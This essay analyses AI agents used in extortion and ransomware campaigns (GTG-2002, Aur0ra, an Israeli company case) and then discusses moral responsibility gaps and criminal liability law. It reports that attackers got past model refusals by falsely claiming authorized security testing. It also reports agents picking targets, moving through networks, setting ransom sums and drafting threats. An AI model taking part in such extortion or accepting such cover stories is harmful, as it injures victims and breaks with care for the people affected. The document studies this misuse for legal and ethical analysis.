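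### One criminal and 17 organizations

In GTG-2002, Claude copied the victims' sensitive files, and the user threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. Unlike ransomware attackers, the user did not encrypt the data.

The user gave Claude a file of standing instructions that listed preferred techniques, explained how to rank targets, and falsely described the work as security testing under official support contracts. Anthropic called the file "simply a preferential guide" and wrote that Claude still decided how to get into the networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Claude also scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, so the choice of victims depended partly on what it found.

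Claude set the demands by reading the victims' financial records and estimating what each might pay. It wrote a separate ransom note for each victim, which cited details such as the number of employees and made threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and penalties that rose in steps. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage and says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

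Claude also drew up "profit plans", which compared ways to make money from a victim. In Anthropic's simulated example, the victim was an organization that received donations. The options were to extort the organization, sell its data, extort individual donors, or combine these, and the plan recommended starting with the organization. The idea of extortion apparently came from the user, whose requests in another simulated document include setting up anonymous channels for extortion and moving on to the next victim when finished.

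Anthropic did not report whether the user read the ransom notes before the victims did, how often the user changed a sum, or how many victims paid. The statement that Claude set the ransoms could therefore mean that Claude made the final decision, or only that the user accepted its proposals.

The cover story about security testing explains less here than it did in GTG-1002. Security testers don't write ransom notes, so an instance of Claude that wrote one had plain evidence of a crime.

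### What Aur0ra's operators kept for themselves

Aur0ra, a ransomware group active since about April 2026, gave its agents a narrower job. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) reported that the Israeli security company Gambit Security found 28 chat sessions on a server that somebody connected with the group had left open to the internet. In these sessions, one or more hackers gave orders to an agent in Cursor, SpaceX's programming tool.

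The security company Sophos recovered further traces of the group's use of Cursor. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, humans broke into the networks and gave the agents logins, targets and objectives. The agents mapped each network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further direction. In some cases they gained control of the system that manages all of a company's accounts. Humans then deployed the ransomware. Three of the companies where agents had got this far later appeared on the site where Aur0ra publishes stolen data.

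Some orders stated only an objective, while others named the tool to use or told the agent to follow an earlier plan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. Most commands failed at first, and the hackers had to refine them. In one message that Sophos recovered, an operator told the agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something "less noisy".

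Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, estimated that the agent probably made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster. If he meant speed, a ten-hour job would take between 6.7 and 7.7 hours with the agent. That is useful to a criminal, but it suggests skilled people using a good assistant more than an autonomous operation.

The operators used Cursor's own model, Composer, along with models from Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot. They used Anthropic's almost exclusively at first and added the others later. Sophos thinks this may reflect a shift from building tools to breaking into networks. The operators told the agents that the attacks were simulations or authorized tests, and Satter reports that Cursor's agent refused only a handful of requests.

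Estimates of the number of victims differ because they cover different periods and kinds of attack. Gambit counted 10 organizations that the hackers used the agent against between April 8 and May 26. CloudSEK (2026), a security company that examined the same kind of exposed material, counted more than 20 organizations in nine countries from April to July, but this figure includes attacks made without AI.

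Nothing published so far shows an agent setting Aur0ra's ransoms. CloudSEK attributes the attacks it studied to an affiliate, a criminal who uses a ransomware group's software for a share of the proceeds. A key hidden in that software gave CloudSEK access to the record of one negotiation, in which the affiliate made an opening demand, set a deadline for publishing the data, and reached a settlement with the victim.

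### The $500,000 demand in Israel

In November 2026, the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 reported that an AI agent had advised hackers on a ransom. According to Israel National News's account of the report, Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a major Israeli company and asked the agent how much the company could pay to keep them private. The agent answered about $500,000 and helped the hackers draft a demand for that amount.

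A company representative replied that his manager would not approve anything close to that sum. Experts had told the company that attacks of this kind usually cost $60,000 to $80,000, so the demand was about six to eight times that amount. The hackers passed this reply to the agent, which read it as a sign that the company would negotiate and recommended presenting the payment as "insurance" against a leak rather than as a penalty.

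Gambit investigated this case too, and the published accounts all draw on its researchers. The accounts differ on whether a group or a single person was behind the attack. NEWSru.co.il (2026), a Russian-language Israeli news site, describes one hacker and adds that nobody has reported whether the company paid.

Saying the agent "set the ransom" somewhat overstates its role in this case, because the hackers asked it for a figure, read the answer and decided to use it. Other extortionists use AI in a similar way. According to Lawfare, a group called FulcrumSec breaks in by simple means that don't require AI, then has AI analyze the stolen data so that the group can justify the size of its demands.

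Neither news account of the attack on the Israeli company mentions Aur0ra, so there is no published evidence of a link. Gambit investigated both cases, and the attackers in both were Russian or spoke Russian. Gambit's August 27 report on Aur0ra also described a second series of attacks, with victims in Israel and five other countries, which Gambit attributed to an Aur0ra operator with medium confidence. But NEWSru.co.il dates the attack on the Israeli company to a few weeks before November 21, so the report could not have covered it.

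### The six decisions in the three cases

All three cases are misuse, and the published accounts do not show an agent exceeding its mandate in any of them. Some of the entries for GTG-2002 are based on the simulated documents in Anthropic's report.

| Decision | GTG-2002 | Aur0ra | Israeli company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | User: money from extortion | Operators: ransoms | Hackers: a ransom |
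| The victims | User: rules for ranking targets. Agent: the search for weak systems | Operators | |
| The methods | User: preferred techniques. Agent: how to get in and what to steal | Operators: the break-in, the ransomware and some steps between. Agents: the other steps | |
| The use made of the results | Agent: the sum, the threats and the deadline, subject to any changes by the user | Affiliate: negotiated at least one ransom | Agent: proposed the sum and a reply. Hackers: demanded the sum |
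| The limits | User: turned off requests for confirmation | Operators: no more password guessing in one attack. Affiliate: no victims in certain countries | |
| When to stop | User: go on to the next victim when finished. Anthropic: banned the accounts | | |

### Many hands

Aur0ra's attacks involved several companies and an unknown number of criminals, so it is hard to say how much each is to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, a term the political theorist Dennis Thompson used in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome.

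Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether that person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. Ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known. He thought two common answers were too crude: blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known or controlled little, and blaming everyone together or only the organization, which ignores how much people's contributions differed.

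The table applies these questions to Aur0ra. The last column is partly inference, because none of the companies has published its own account.

| Contributor | Contribution | What it knew | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who carried out the attacks | Chose the victims, broke in, directed the agents, deployed the ransomware | That they were extorting companies | All of it |
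| Whoever supplied the ransomware | Provided the software for a share of each ransom | What the software was for | The encryption, though not the theft of data |
| The money launderers | Moved the ransoms toward cash | Not published | The payout |
| Cursor and SpaceX | Ran the tool and supplied one of the models | Not published | Possibly the agents' part, by closing the accounts |
| Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot | Supplied the other models | At most, what reached their own models | Their own models' part |
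| The agents | Searched networks and collected passwords | The orders, and a false story about testing | Their own steps, by refusing |
| Authors of public attack code | Wrote programs that the affiliate copied | That attackers as well as defenders use such code | Little, once the code was public |

Thompson's argument gives the criminals no excuse. An official in the governments he describes may not know what the others are doing, but anyone who builds or deploys ransomware knows what it is for. The problem of many hands therefore applies mainly to the companies.

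The problem may be worse for the model developers because the operators used several models, and a developer can see requests to its own model but not what the same user asks of a competitor's. Cursor was in a better position because all the models worked through its tool, although it is not known what Cursor recorded or checked. Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic did not respond to Satter's requests for comment.

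Thompson did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. A developer might make a similar argument, that refusing would have achieved nothing because the operators had other models at hand. A burglar's driver is still to blame when another driver was available, but that driver knew about the burglary. The comparison applies to a developer whose model complied because of a cover story only if someone shows that the developer was careless.

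Blaming one contributor does not have to reduce the blame on the others. If Cursor was careless, it is to blame for that carelessness, and the extortionist is just as guilty. The ransom money, by contrast, was a fixed amount that the contributors divided. CloudSEK and the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs traced payments that split 35/65, 21/79, 46/54 and 40/60, and CloudSEK learned that affiliates negotiate their share separately for each victim.

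Someone can also contribute to an outcome without deserving blame for it. Sophos points out that ordinary precautions, such as installing updates, still work against attacks of this kind, so some victims could probably have kept Aur0ra out. But few people would say that a shop with a weak lock shares the guilt for a burglary.

GTG-2002 involved far fewer people. Anthropic wrote that AI can give a single operator the impact of an entire criminal team. In a human team, the hacker, the analyst who reads the stolen accounts and the negotiator who names the price would each have to answer for their part. Here one person used an agent for all three jobs. That leaves fewer people who could be responsible, but some of the decisions may not be attributable to any person.

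### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this worry its usual name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior well enough. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can normally do this, and an operator who misuses the machine is responsible for that misuse. But a machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict everything it will do, so it may cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

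Current agents can cause the same difficulty without learning during an operation. Anthropic could not have predicted the sums Claude would demand from these 17 organizations, and the user may not have been able to either.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately kills enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commander who sent it into battle did not choose those targets. Sparrow thought that punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to fully control but are too immature to bear full responsibility. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the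 deaths in it.

Both arguments depend on a person who did not want the harm. Sparrow's commander wanted to win a battle lawfully, but the weapon also killed prisoners. In GTG-2002, however, the user intended to frighten organizations into paying, and Claude helped do that. Not knowing the sum in advance is a weak excuse for someone who ordered a ransom demand.

Johannes Himmelreich questioned the argument even for weapons in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argued that it wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander who doesn't choose each target still influences what happens, and being in command can be enough to make a superior responsible. His objection is even stronger in the case of an extortionist, who could have prevented every ransom demand by not starting the campaign.

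In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asked defenders of the idea of a responsibility gap to explain more precisely when one arises and why it would be bad. Harm can occur with nobody to blame, as in a landslide, and people don't usually see this as a moral problem. Defenders can reply that an agent that reads a clinic's accounts to set a ransom is unlike a landslide, because it chooses how much harm to do. But that reply explains why the absence of a culprit feels strange, not quite why it is bad.

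### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate had treated several different problems as one. They separated the question of blame from questions about explanation and prevention. These distinctions are useful here because the extortion cases raise only some of the problems.

A culpability gap exists when nobody is a fitting target of blame for a harm. The extortion cases leave hardly any such gap, since the users meant to extort money and knew it was wrong.

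A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain what happened or their own part in it. This gap is easier to find in the extortion case. If the Israeli company asked why the price was $500,000, the hackers could answer only that an agent had looked at the files and estimated that the company could afford it. A human negotiator would have had reasons for the price, even if he lied about them. The hackers might be able to get a reason from the agent, but it could be a plausible story that played no role in producing the figure.

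Public accountability concerns the duty of public institutions to explain their decisions to citizens. It has little to do with extortionists, who have no such duty, but it could matter for the government bodies among the 17 organizations, which have to explain how they lost people's data. They would face much the same problem if human hackers had stolen the data.

The last gap, in active responsibility, exists when people do not recognize or take up their duty to prevent harm. Cursor might rely on the model developers to refuse criminal requests, while the developers rely on Cursor to watch its customers. Each could think its own conduct reasonable while leaving the other to catch the dangerous pattern. There is no public evidence that this happened with Aur0ra, but the arrangement makes it possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to close all four gaps by building systems for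 meaningful human control, but this would help little if the human in control is the extortionist.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher described another gap. People who are wronged usually want someone punished for it. Danaher argued that as robots cause more harm, this wish will often have no proper target, because robots do not deserve punishment and the humans around them may not be guilty enough. He feared that people would then punish scapegoats, or lose respect for the law when it punished no one. But he also saw an opportunity for those who think societies should care less about retribution.

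In the extortion cases, somebody does deserve punishment, but the hackers are anonymous and may live in countries that will not extradite them. This is an old problem with computer crime, and better ways of tracing an agent to its user would reduce it. Danaher's warning about scapegoats still applies, because victims can name Anthropic or Cursor but not the person who extorted them, so they may blame a company regardless of how careless it was. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Steven Kraaijeveld, 2020) questions whether the wish for retribution deserves this much weight. A victim who shares that doubt could still want the culprit caught, if only to protect other people.

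### The gang leader who leaves the details to others

The user is responsible for the extortion, but if nobody read the ransom notes before Claude displayed them, no human chose the specific sum or threat. Comparing this case with a human gang makes it easier to judge whether that matters morally.

A gang leader might tell a subordinate to make a clinic pay and add that he does not want to hear the details. The subordinate then reads the clinic's accounts, demands $300,000, and threatens to send patients' psychiatric records to their employers. The leader is to blame for the extortion. Most people would also blame him for the threat, because he ordered extortion without ruling out any method, and threatening to expose secrets is a common one. The subordinate is also to blame, since he thought of using the records.

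If an agent replaces the subordinate and makes the same choices, the leader seems no less to blame, because he has given the same order with the same indifference and the clinic faces the same threat. If leaving details to an agent reduced his guilt, criminals would have a reason to specify as little as possible.

With an agent in the subordinate's place, there is no second person to blame. Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap can say that this leaves nothing unexplained, because blame is not a fixed amount and no one has to take on the subordinate's share. Defenders can say that using the patients' records was a cruel choice, and that the cruelty can no longer be attributed to anyone.

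Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) suggests a way to take both points seriously. He argued that responsibility comes in several forms, and that a person who lacks one may still bear another. An act can reveal something about a person's character. The person can also owe an explanation for it, or be a proper target of anger and sanctions. The gang leader deserves the sanctions regardless of who thought of the threat. He may be unable to explain why the agent chose the psychiatric records, and their use reveals less about him than if he had picked them himself. But it does reveal that he did not care what happened to the patients, which may be no better than cruelty.

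Suppose two users give their agents identical instructions to extort someone. One agent demands $75,000 and the other demands $500,000, which ruins the victim. The second user has caused more harm, even though both users made the same choices. Philosophers have discussed cases like this since the 1970s, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel wrote about "moral luck". For example, two drivers may be equally drunk, but only one hits and kills a pedestrian. People disagree about whether that driver is more blameworthy, but nobody concludes that no one is responsible for the death. The part of the ransom that depends on the agent looks much more like this kind of luck than like harm for which no one is responsible.

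The published accounts provide only some of the facts this reasoning needs. In the Israeli case, the hackers saw the $500,000 figure before they demanded it, so they chose it in the ordinary sense, and no responsibility for it is left unassigned. The same is true of GTG-2002 if the user read Claude's ransom notes and left them unchanged. Responsibility is unclear only if the notes reached the victims before the user read them. That is possible, but Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied it.

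The case for a gap is strongest when an agent does something that even an extortionist would not expect. Suppose the agent in the clinic example contacts the director's young son and tells him that his father will go to prison unless the clinic pays. The leader did not intend this and may never have imagined it. But while Sparrow's commander may have good reason to accept some risk to others in a just war, the leader had no good reason to expose the clinic to any risk. Even if he could not foresee this particular threat, he is to blame for releasing an agent without limits against people he meant to frighten. A court might not be able to convict him for the threat, because criminal law often requires more specific intent or foresight than moral blame does.

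A gap in responsibility is therefore more likely where the user did nothing wrong. Andrew, whose agent canceled a stranger's gym reservation, had no criminal purpose that could make him answerable for what followed. If his request was reasonable and Anthropic had taken reasonable care, the stranger could have lost the place without anyone being to blame. The extortion victims lost much more, but they can blame the criminal who used the agent, even if they don't know who that is.

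The absence of a human subordinate may matter more for preventing crimes than for assigning blame. A human subordinate can refuse the order, warn the clinic or testify against the leader, and fear of prison gives him a reason to do so. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully far less often than language models did. A leader who relies on an AI agent has to worry only about its refusals and its logs. In Aur0ra's case, the agent rarely refused, but investigators learned much of what they know from its logs because someone had left the server open.

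## Criminal liability of a user whose agent planned the offence

A gang leader can be morally to blame for a threat he never imagined, but that is usually not enough to convict him. The prosecutor has to prove that the defendant did what the law prohibits (actus reus) and had the required state of mind when he did it (mens rea). When an agent plans a crime, these elements can be split between the agent and the user. The agent carries out the prohibited act, but the law does not recognize it as having a guilty mind, and the user who may have one does little except type a sentence.

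The mental element comes in degrees. The Model Penal Code, a draft that many American states have borrowed from, lists four. A person acts purposely if he wants the result, knowingly if he is practically certain of it, recklessly if he is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without justification, and negligently if he should have been aware of the risk but wasn't. English law uses similar ideas. A single crime can require different degrees for different parts, such as intention for entering a computer and recklessness for the damage that follows.

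The state of mind has to exist at the time of the conduct, so approval afterwards does not count. The greedy thief who named one shop isn't guilty of his agent's other break-ins merely because he would have been delighted for it to rob thousands. A prosecutor would have to show that he had other shops in mind when he gave the order, or that he learned what the agent was doing and told it to carry on.

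### Ways to link a user to an agent's act

The most direct way to hold the user liable is to treat the agent as the user's instrument. Criminal law has long treated some people this way, under the doctrine of innocent agency. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and called it medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where a small child found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, although the poison reached the baby at a time and in a way she had not planned. A US federal rule fits AI agents even better, because it does not require that a person do the act. It covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if he did it himself.

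The closest precedent involving software is *United States v. Morris*. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It guessed passwords, exploited flaws and found its own targets. It spread much faster than Morris had expected and crashed machines across the country. He argued that the prosecution had to prove he intended the damage. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1991, holding that the statute of the time required intent only for the unauthorized access. A user can therefore be guilty of breaking into computers he never picked, through software whose behavior surprised him. But Morris knew he had built something that would enter other people's machines, and the instrument doctrine does not apply when the user did not intend any break-in.

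Complicity and conspiracy require a second person with a guilty mind. An accomplice helps or encourages a crime that someone else commits, and a conspiracy is an agreement between at least two persons. Since an agent is not a person in law, a lone user can't conspire with it. Both doctrines still apply among the humans in an operation, such as Aur0ra's hackers and the people who laundered its ransoms.

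Losing the rules on conspiracy and complicity can matter a good deal to a prosecutor. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a conspirator is guilty of any reasonably foreseeable crime that the others commit to further the plan. The rule applied to Daniel Pinkerton even though he was in prison when his brother committed some of the crimes. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a man guided attackers to a pub without knowing what kind of attack they had planned. He was guilty as an accomplice because the bomb they used was among the possibilities he had in mind. A leader who tells a human subordinate to make money by any means risks conviction under rules like these. If he gives an agent the same order, neither rule applies directly, and the prosecutor has to show what the leader himself intended. Using an agent instead of a subordinate could therefore help the leader in court,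 though his moral blame is the same.

Companies have a similar advantage when they use AI agents instead of employees. The law professor Paul Ohm said at a 2026 Senate hearing that reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). American law can attribute an employee's crime to the company if the employee was doing his job and meant at least partly to benefit the company, but it has no equivalent established rule for AI agents.

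Some American states also hold an accomplice guilty of further crimes that were the natural and probable consequence of the one he helped with. This could make him liable when a subordinate turns a theft into extortion, but the rule is part of complicity law and so has the same limit. It is also controversial. The Model Penal Code omits it, and the UK Supreme Court rejected a similar rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), ruling that foresight of a further crime is evidence of intention but cannot replace it.

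Transferred intent covers harm to an unintended victim. If a man shoots at one person and kills another, his intention to kill carries over. A user's intention could also carry over if an agent, told to break into one shop, entered another by mistake. It is less clear whether it would if the agent chose the other shop deliberately, against orders. The intention carries over only to the same kind of harm. In *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at some people and broke a window, and the court overturned his conviction for the damage because he had not intended it. Similarly, a user's intention to steal a clinic's files does not carry over to a threat against the director's son.

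Recklessness looks better suited to delegation, because anyone who gives an agent a broad order knows it may do something unexpected. But computer crime laws make limited use of it. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) provision on recklessly causing damage could apply to a company that deliberately disables an agent's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. However, recklessness in that provision concerns only the damage, so the prosecutor must still prove intentional access without authorization.

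Former Justice Department lawyers disagree about such cases in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, said the department could use existing statutes against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to a company that never told the agent to enter another network. The wording of the CFAA favors Raj's view.

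In 2011, the US Supreme Court set out two conditions for wilful blindness. The defendant must have believed there was a high probability that a fact existed, and he must have taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A user who sees unexplained money arrive overnight, suspects his agent is stealing it, and deletes the logs without reading them would probably meet both. Someone who thinks his agent might break the law next week would not, since he does not believe that it probably will. Wilful blindness can replace only knowledge, so where a crime requires intention, the prosecutor still has to prove intention.

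### Whose access it is when an agent acts for a user

The CFAA punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, so a court has to decide who accessed the computer. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit addressed this question in a civil case on August 4, 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, then sued. In March 2026, a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

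The appeals court lifted that order. Smith (2026), writing for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the statute refers to access by a person and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity probably does not.

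The court also worried that if Perplexity were the intruder, its customers might be guilty of conspiring with it or helping it, just for asking an agent to shop. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress wanted this. Judges also read ambiguous criminal statutes in favor of the defendant, and since the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, the same reading applies in civil cases.

The ruling helps prosecutors because a thief who delegates to an agent can't defend himself by saying that the agent, or the company behind it, entered the shop's system. But the ruling decides only who accessed the computer, and the users in this case had told the agent to go to Amazon, mostly to use their own accounts. The court did not consider a user whose agent finds its own targets, and it remains open in this court whether such a user "intentionally" accesses a computer he has never heard of.

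Lawyers have stressed that the decision left much else open. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court did not decide whether the access was unauthorized or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that a civil claim requires. The court also did not address other claims, such as those for negligence. The decision concerned a temporary order, so Amazon could still win at trial. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result but thought Perplexity might still face legal trouble. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's piece, added that a company could become the legally relevant actor by crossing a line that nobody has yet defined. He also asked what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, who now count as the ones accessing Amazon.

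That line could depend on control or on autonomy. The opinion leaves open that a company might control its agent in a way that means the company itself enters the other computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that an agent with greater autonomy might also lead to a different result. These conditions are separate, because an agent that chooses its own victims has more autonomy, but its developer may have no more control over it than Perplexity had over the Assistant. It would be odd if a criminal could make the developer the intruder by giving the agent a vaguer order.

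### Four instructions, from precise to vague

Suppose four users each give an agent one of the instructions below, and each agent then breaks into a computer by a method its user did not choose. The relevant CFAA crime is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. A criminal charge does not require the $5,000 loss. Johnson reports that Justice Department rules also require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

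The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits delegation unusually well. Under section 1, a person commits a crime if he causes a computer to perform any function, intending to get access to a program or data and knowing that this access is unauthorized. The user's own computer performs a function when he sends the instruction, so he can complete the conduct element before the agent does anything. His intention also need not concern any particular computer, program or data.

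| Instruction | To prove under the US Act | To prove under the UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| "Copy this company's database." | The user meant the agent to enter the company's system and knew the facts that made this unauthorized. | He meant to get at the data and knew he had no permission. |
| "Get card data from shops in these countries." | He meant the agent to enter shops' systems without authorization, whichever shops they turned out to be. | The same. If he planned to use the cards for fraud, section 2 allows a heavier sentence. |
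| "Earn me $10,000 by any means." | He meant the agent to break into computers, at least if that was a way to earn the money. | He had this intention when he sent the instruction, and he knew such access would be unauthorized. |
| "Book me this class." | He meant the agent to go beyond what the gym's system allowed him. | He meant to get access that he knew the gym had not allowed. |

The instruction to copy a database is precise but not necessarily criminal, because the user could own the company or have been hired to test its security. The case therefore depends on whether he knew he had no permission. How the agent got in hardly matters, since neither law requires the user to know the method. If he falsely told the model that he had a testing contract, the lie is good evidence against him. The users of Cairn and the operators of GTG-1002 told lies of this kind to get past the models' refusals,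 and may have left a record that they knew they needed permission.

Asking for card data from shops in several countries is vaguer but in one respect easier to prosecute, because hardly anybody could believe that the shops had agreed to hand over their customers' card numbers. The UK Act expressly rules out the defence that the user didn't know which shops the agent would pick, and the *Morris* decision supports the same conclusion in the United States. But the user is not automatically guilty of everything else the agent does there. If it encrypts a shop's files and demands a ransom, a charge of extortion requires proof that he intended extortion too.

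The demand for $10,000 is the difficult case. Suppose the agent meets it by copying a company's customer records and selling them. A person can earn $10,000 lawfully, and the instruction does not mention anyone else's computers. "By any means" might be an order to commit crimes if necessary or a careless way of saying "try hard".

The prosecutor's best argument is conditional intention. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker could have the required intention to kill or seriously hurt a driver even if he meant to do so only if the driver resisted. Likewise, a user who thinks "hack somebody if you have to" intends the hacking, while one who never considered it does not. A user who saw that the agent might break the law and didn't care was reckless, which isn't enough for the basic access crime in either country. For the same reason, the indifferent thief,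 whose mandate had no clear limit, could escape conviction for some of the crimes.

A jury would look at more than the one sentence. A user who typed it into Cairn, whose agents look for ways to break in, would have trouble claiming that he expected market research. That claim would be much more plausible if he had typed the same words into an ordinary assistant. Earlier messages could also show what he had in mind. If he later read that the agent had broken into one company and replied "good, find more", he would have the necessary intention for the break-ins that followed.

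He may also commit a separate crime when he accepts the money. UK money laundering law can apply to someone who keeps the proceeds of a crime while knowing or suspecting where they came from. A court that can't convict the user of the hacking could therefore still convict him of money laundering for keeping the $10,000. US federal law generally requires him to know that the money came from some kind of crime, though wilful blindness can count as knowledge. These charges don't apply if the agent never earned anything.

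Andrew, in Australia, asked his agent to book a class. Under US or UK law, he would very probably have been innocent of the early booking, because he had asked only for a place. By his second request he knew about the flaw, but a question about the waiting list is weak evidence that he wanted a stranger's reservation canceled. Section 3 of the UK Act separately criminalizes impairing a computer or its data, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. But the defendant must also know at the time that the act is unauthorized, and Andrew learned of the cancellation only afterwards.

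His position would get worse with every further request. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argued that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could claim ignorance of the danger, because after several incidents everybody knows what agents can do. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a user who keeps sending the same agent back to the gym. The argument seems reasonable for recklessness but weaker for intention, because knowing that an agent can do something is different from wanting it to. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for hacks like the one at Hugging Face under the current statute.

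### Enforcement so far

On June 2, 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and federal identity fraud and wire fraud laws when someone uses AI to break into or damage a computer. The order expressly includes "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully for later criminal use. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that the order creates no new crimes. It can make prosecution of the user who wanted card data more likely, but it doesn't change what a prosecutor has to prove against the $10,000 user.

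In September 2026, at a hearing prompted by the companies' incidents, FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it can't punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal then changed and spread. Patel distinguished the two groups by intention, which fits the CFAA, but he was talking about people who make models and did not discuss a user who gives a lawful model a vague goal. Attorney General Todd Blanche said, less specifically, that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

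A Korean case is the closest to the kind of prosecution discussed here. In October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had arrested seven people for allegedly hacking about 90 organizations, stealing 8.2 million records and demanding a combined 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 of the victims. The alleged ringleader had already been handed over to prosecutors. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*, he had worked in security testing and began to use generative AI extensively in August, nearly a year after the first attacks. The police said this greatly expanded the operation, but the published account does not show what the AI decided. Because several people were involved, including some recruited to telephone the victims, prosecutors may not need to attribute any of the AI's decisions to anyone.

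Another Korean investigation may raise the question more directly. At least nine banks reported attempted break-ins in late September 2026, and the security company CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to one person using a Chinese-made agent and Claude Code. Geo News' *China-based hacker used AI agent, Claude Code to target South Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker had asked Claude to write a résumé and supplied an age, an education and a town in China. CrowdStrike warned that these details do not definitively identify anyone, and no one had been arrested when the company published its findings.

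As of December 2026, no court appears to have convicted a user of a crime whose victims or methods an agent had chosen. This is weak evidence about whether the law could support a conviction, because many of the known attackers seem to be in countries that rarely extradite suspects, and a prosecutor with clear evidence of intent could charge an ordinary hacking offense without raising the agent's role.

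### The Law Commission's discussion paper

*AI and the Law* (July 2025), by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, examines these problems more generally. It starts from the fact that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, because it has no legal personality, so somebody else has to answer for what it does. Where no person meets the conditions for liability, there is a "liability gap". This is narrower than the responsibility gap that philosophers discuss, since a person can be morally to blame without having broken any law.

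The paper's main criminal example is a company that lets an AI system write to investors without checking the messages. The system learns that false statements sell more investments. English law makes it a crime to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know about any particular false statement, because nobody read the messages. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If the system had been thoroughly tested and the risk had seemed remote, perhaps nobody would be guilty.

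That gap could cover honest businesses but hardly an extortionist, since he wants the harm. It comes closer to covering the user who wants $10,000, particularly if he chose a well-tested assistant and had no reason to suspect it would steal.

The Law Commission's other concern is causation. A defendant is normally responsible for a result only if it would not have happened without his conduct, and an unconnected event can break the chain of causation. The Law Commission suggests that a defendant might argue that an AI system's unpredicted output breaks the chain. That argument should fail for most delegated crimes. When a user orders an agent to find a victim, the agent's choice is connected with that order, and it is unpredictable because the user left it open.

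The Law Commission made no proposals for reform and pointed out that a liability gap isn't always a defect, since the law also leaves many harms caused by humans unpunished. Two months later, its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) listed projects on product liability for new technologies and on automated decisions by public bodies. Judging by their titles, none of the new projects concerns criminal liability for the acts of AI.

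### Proposals to punish the agent

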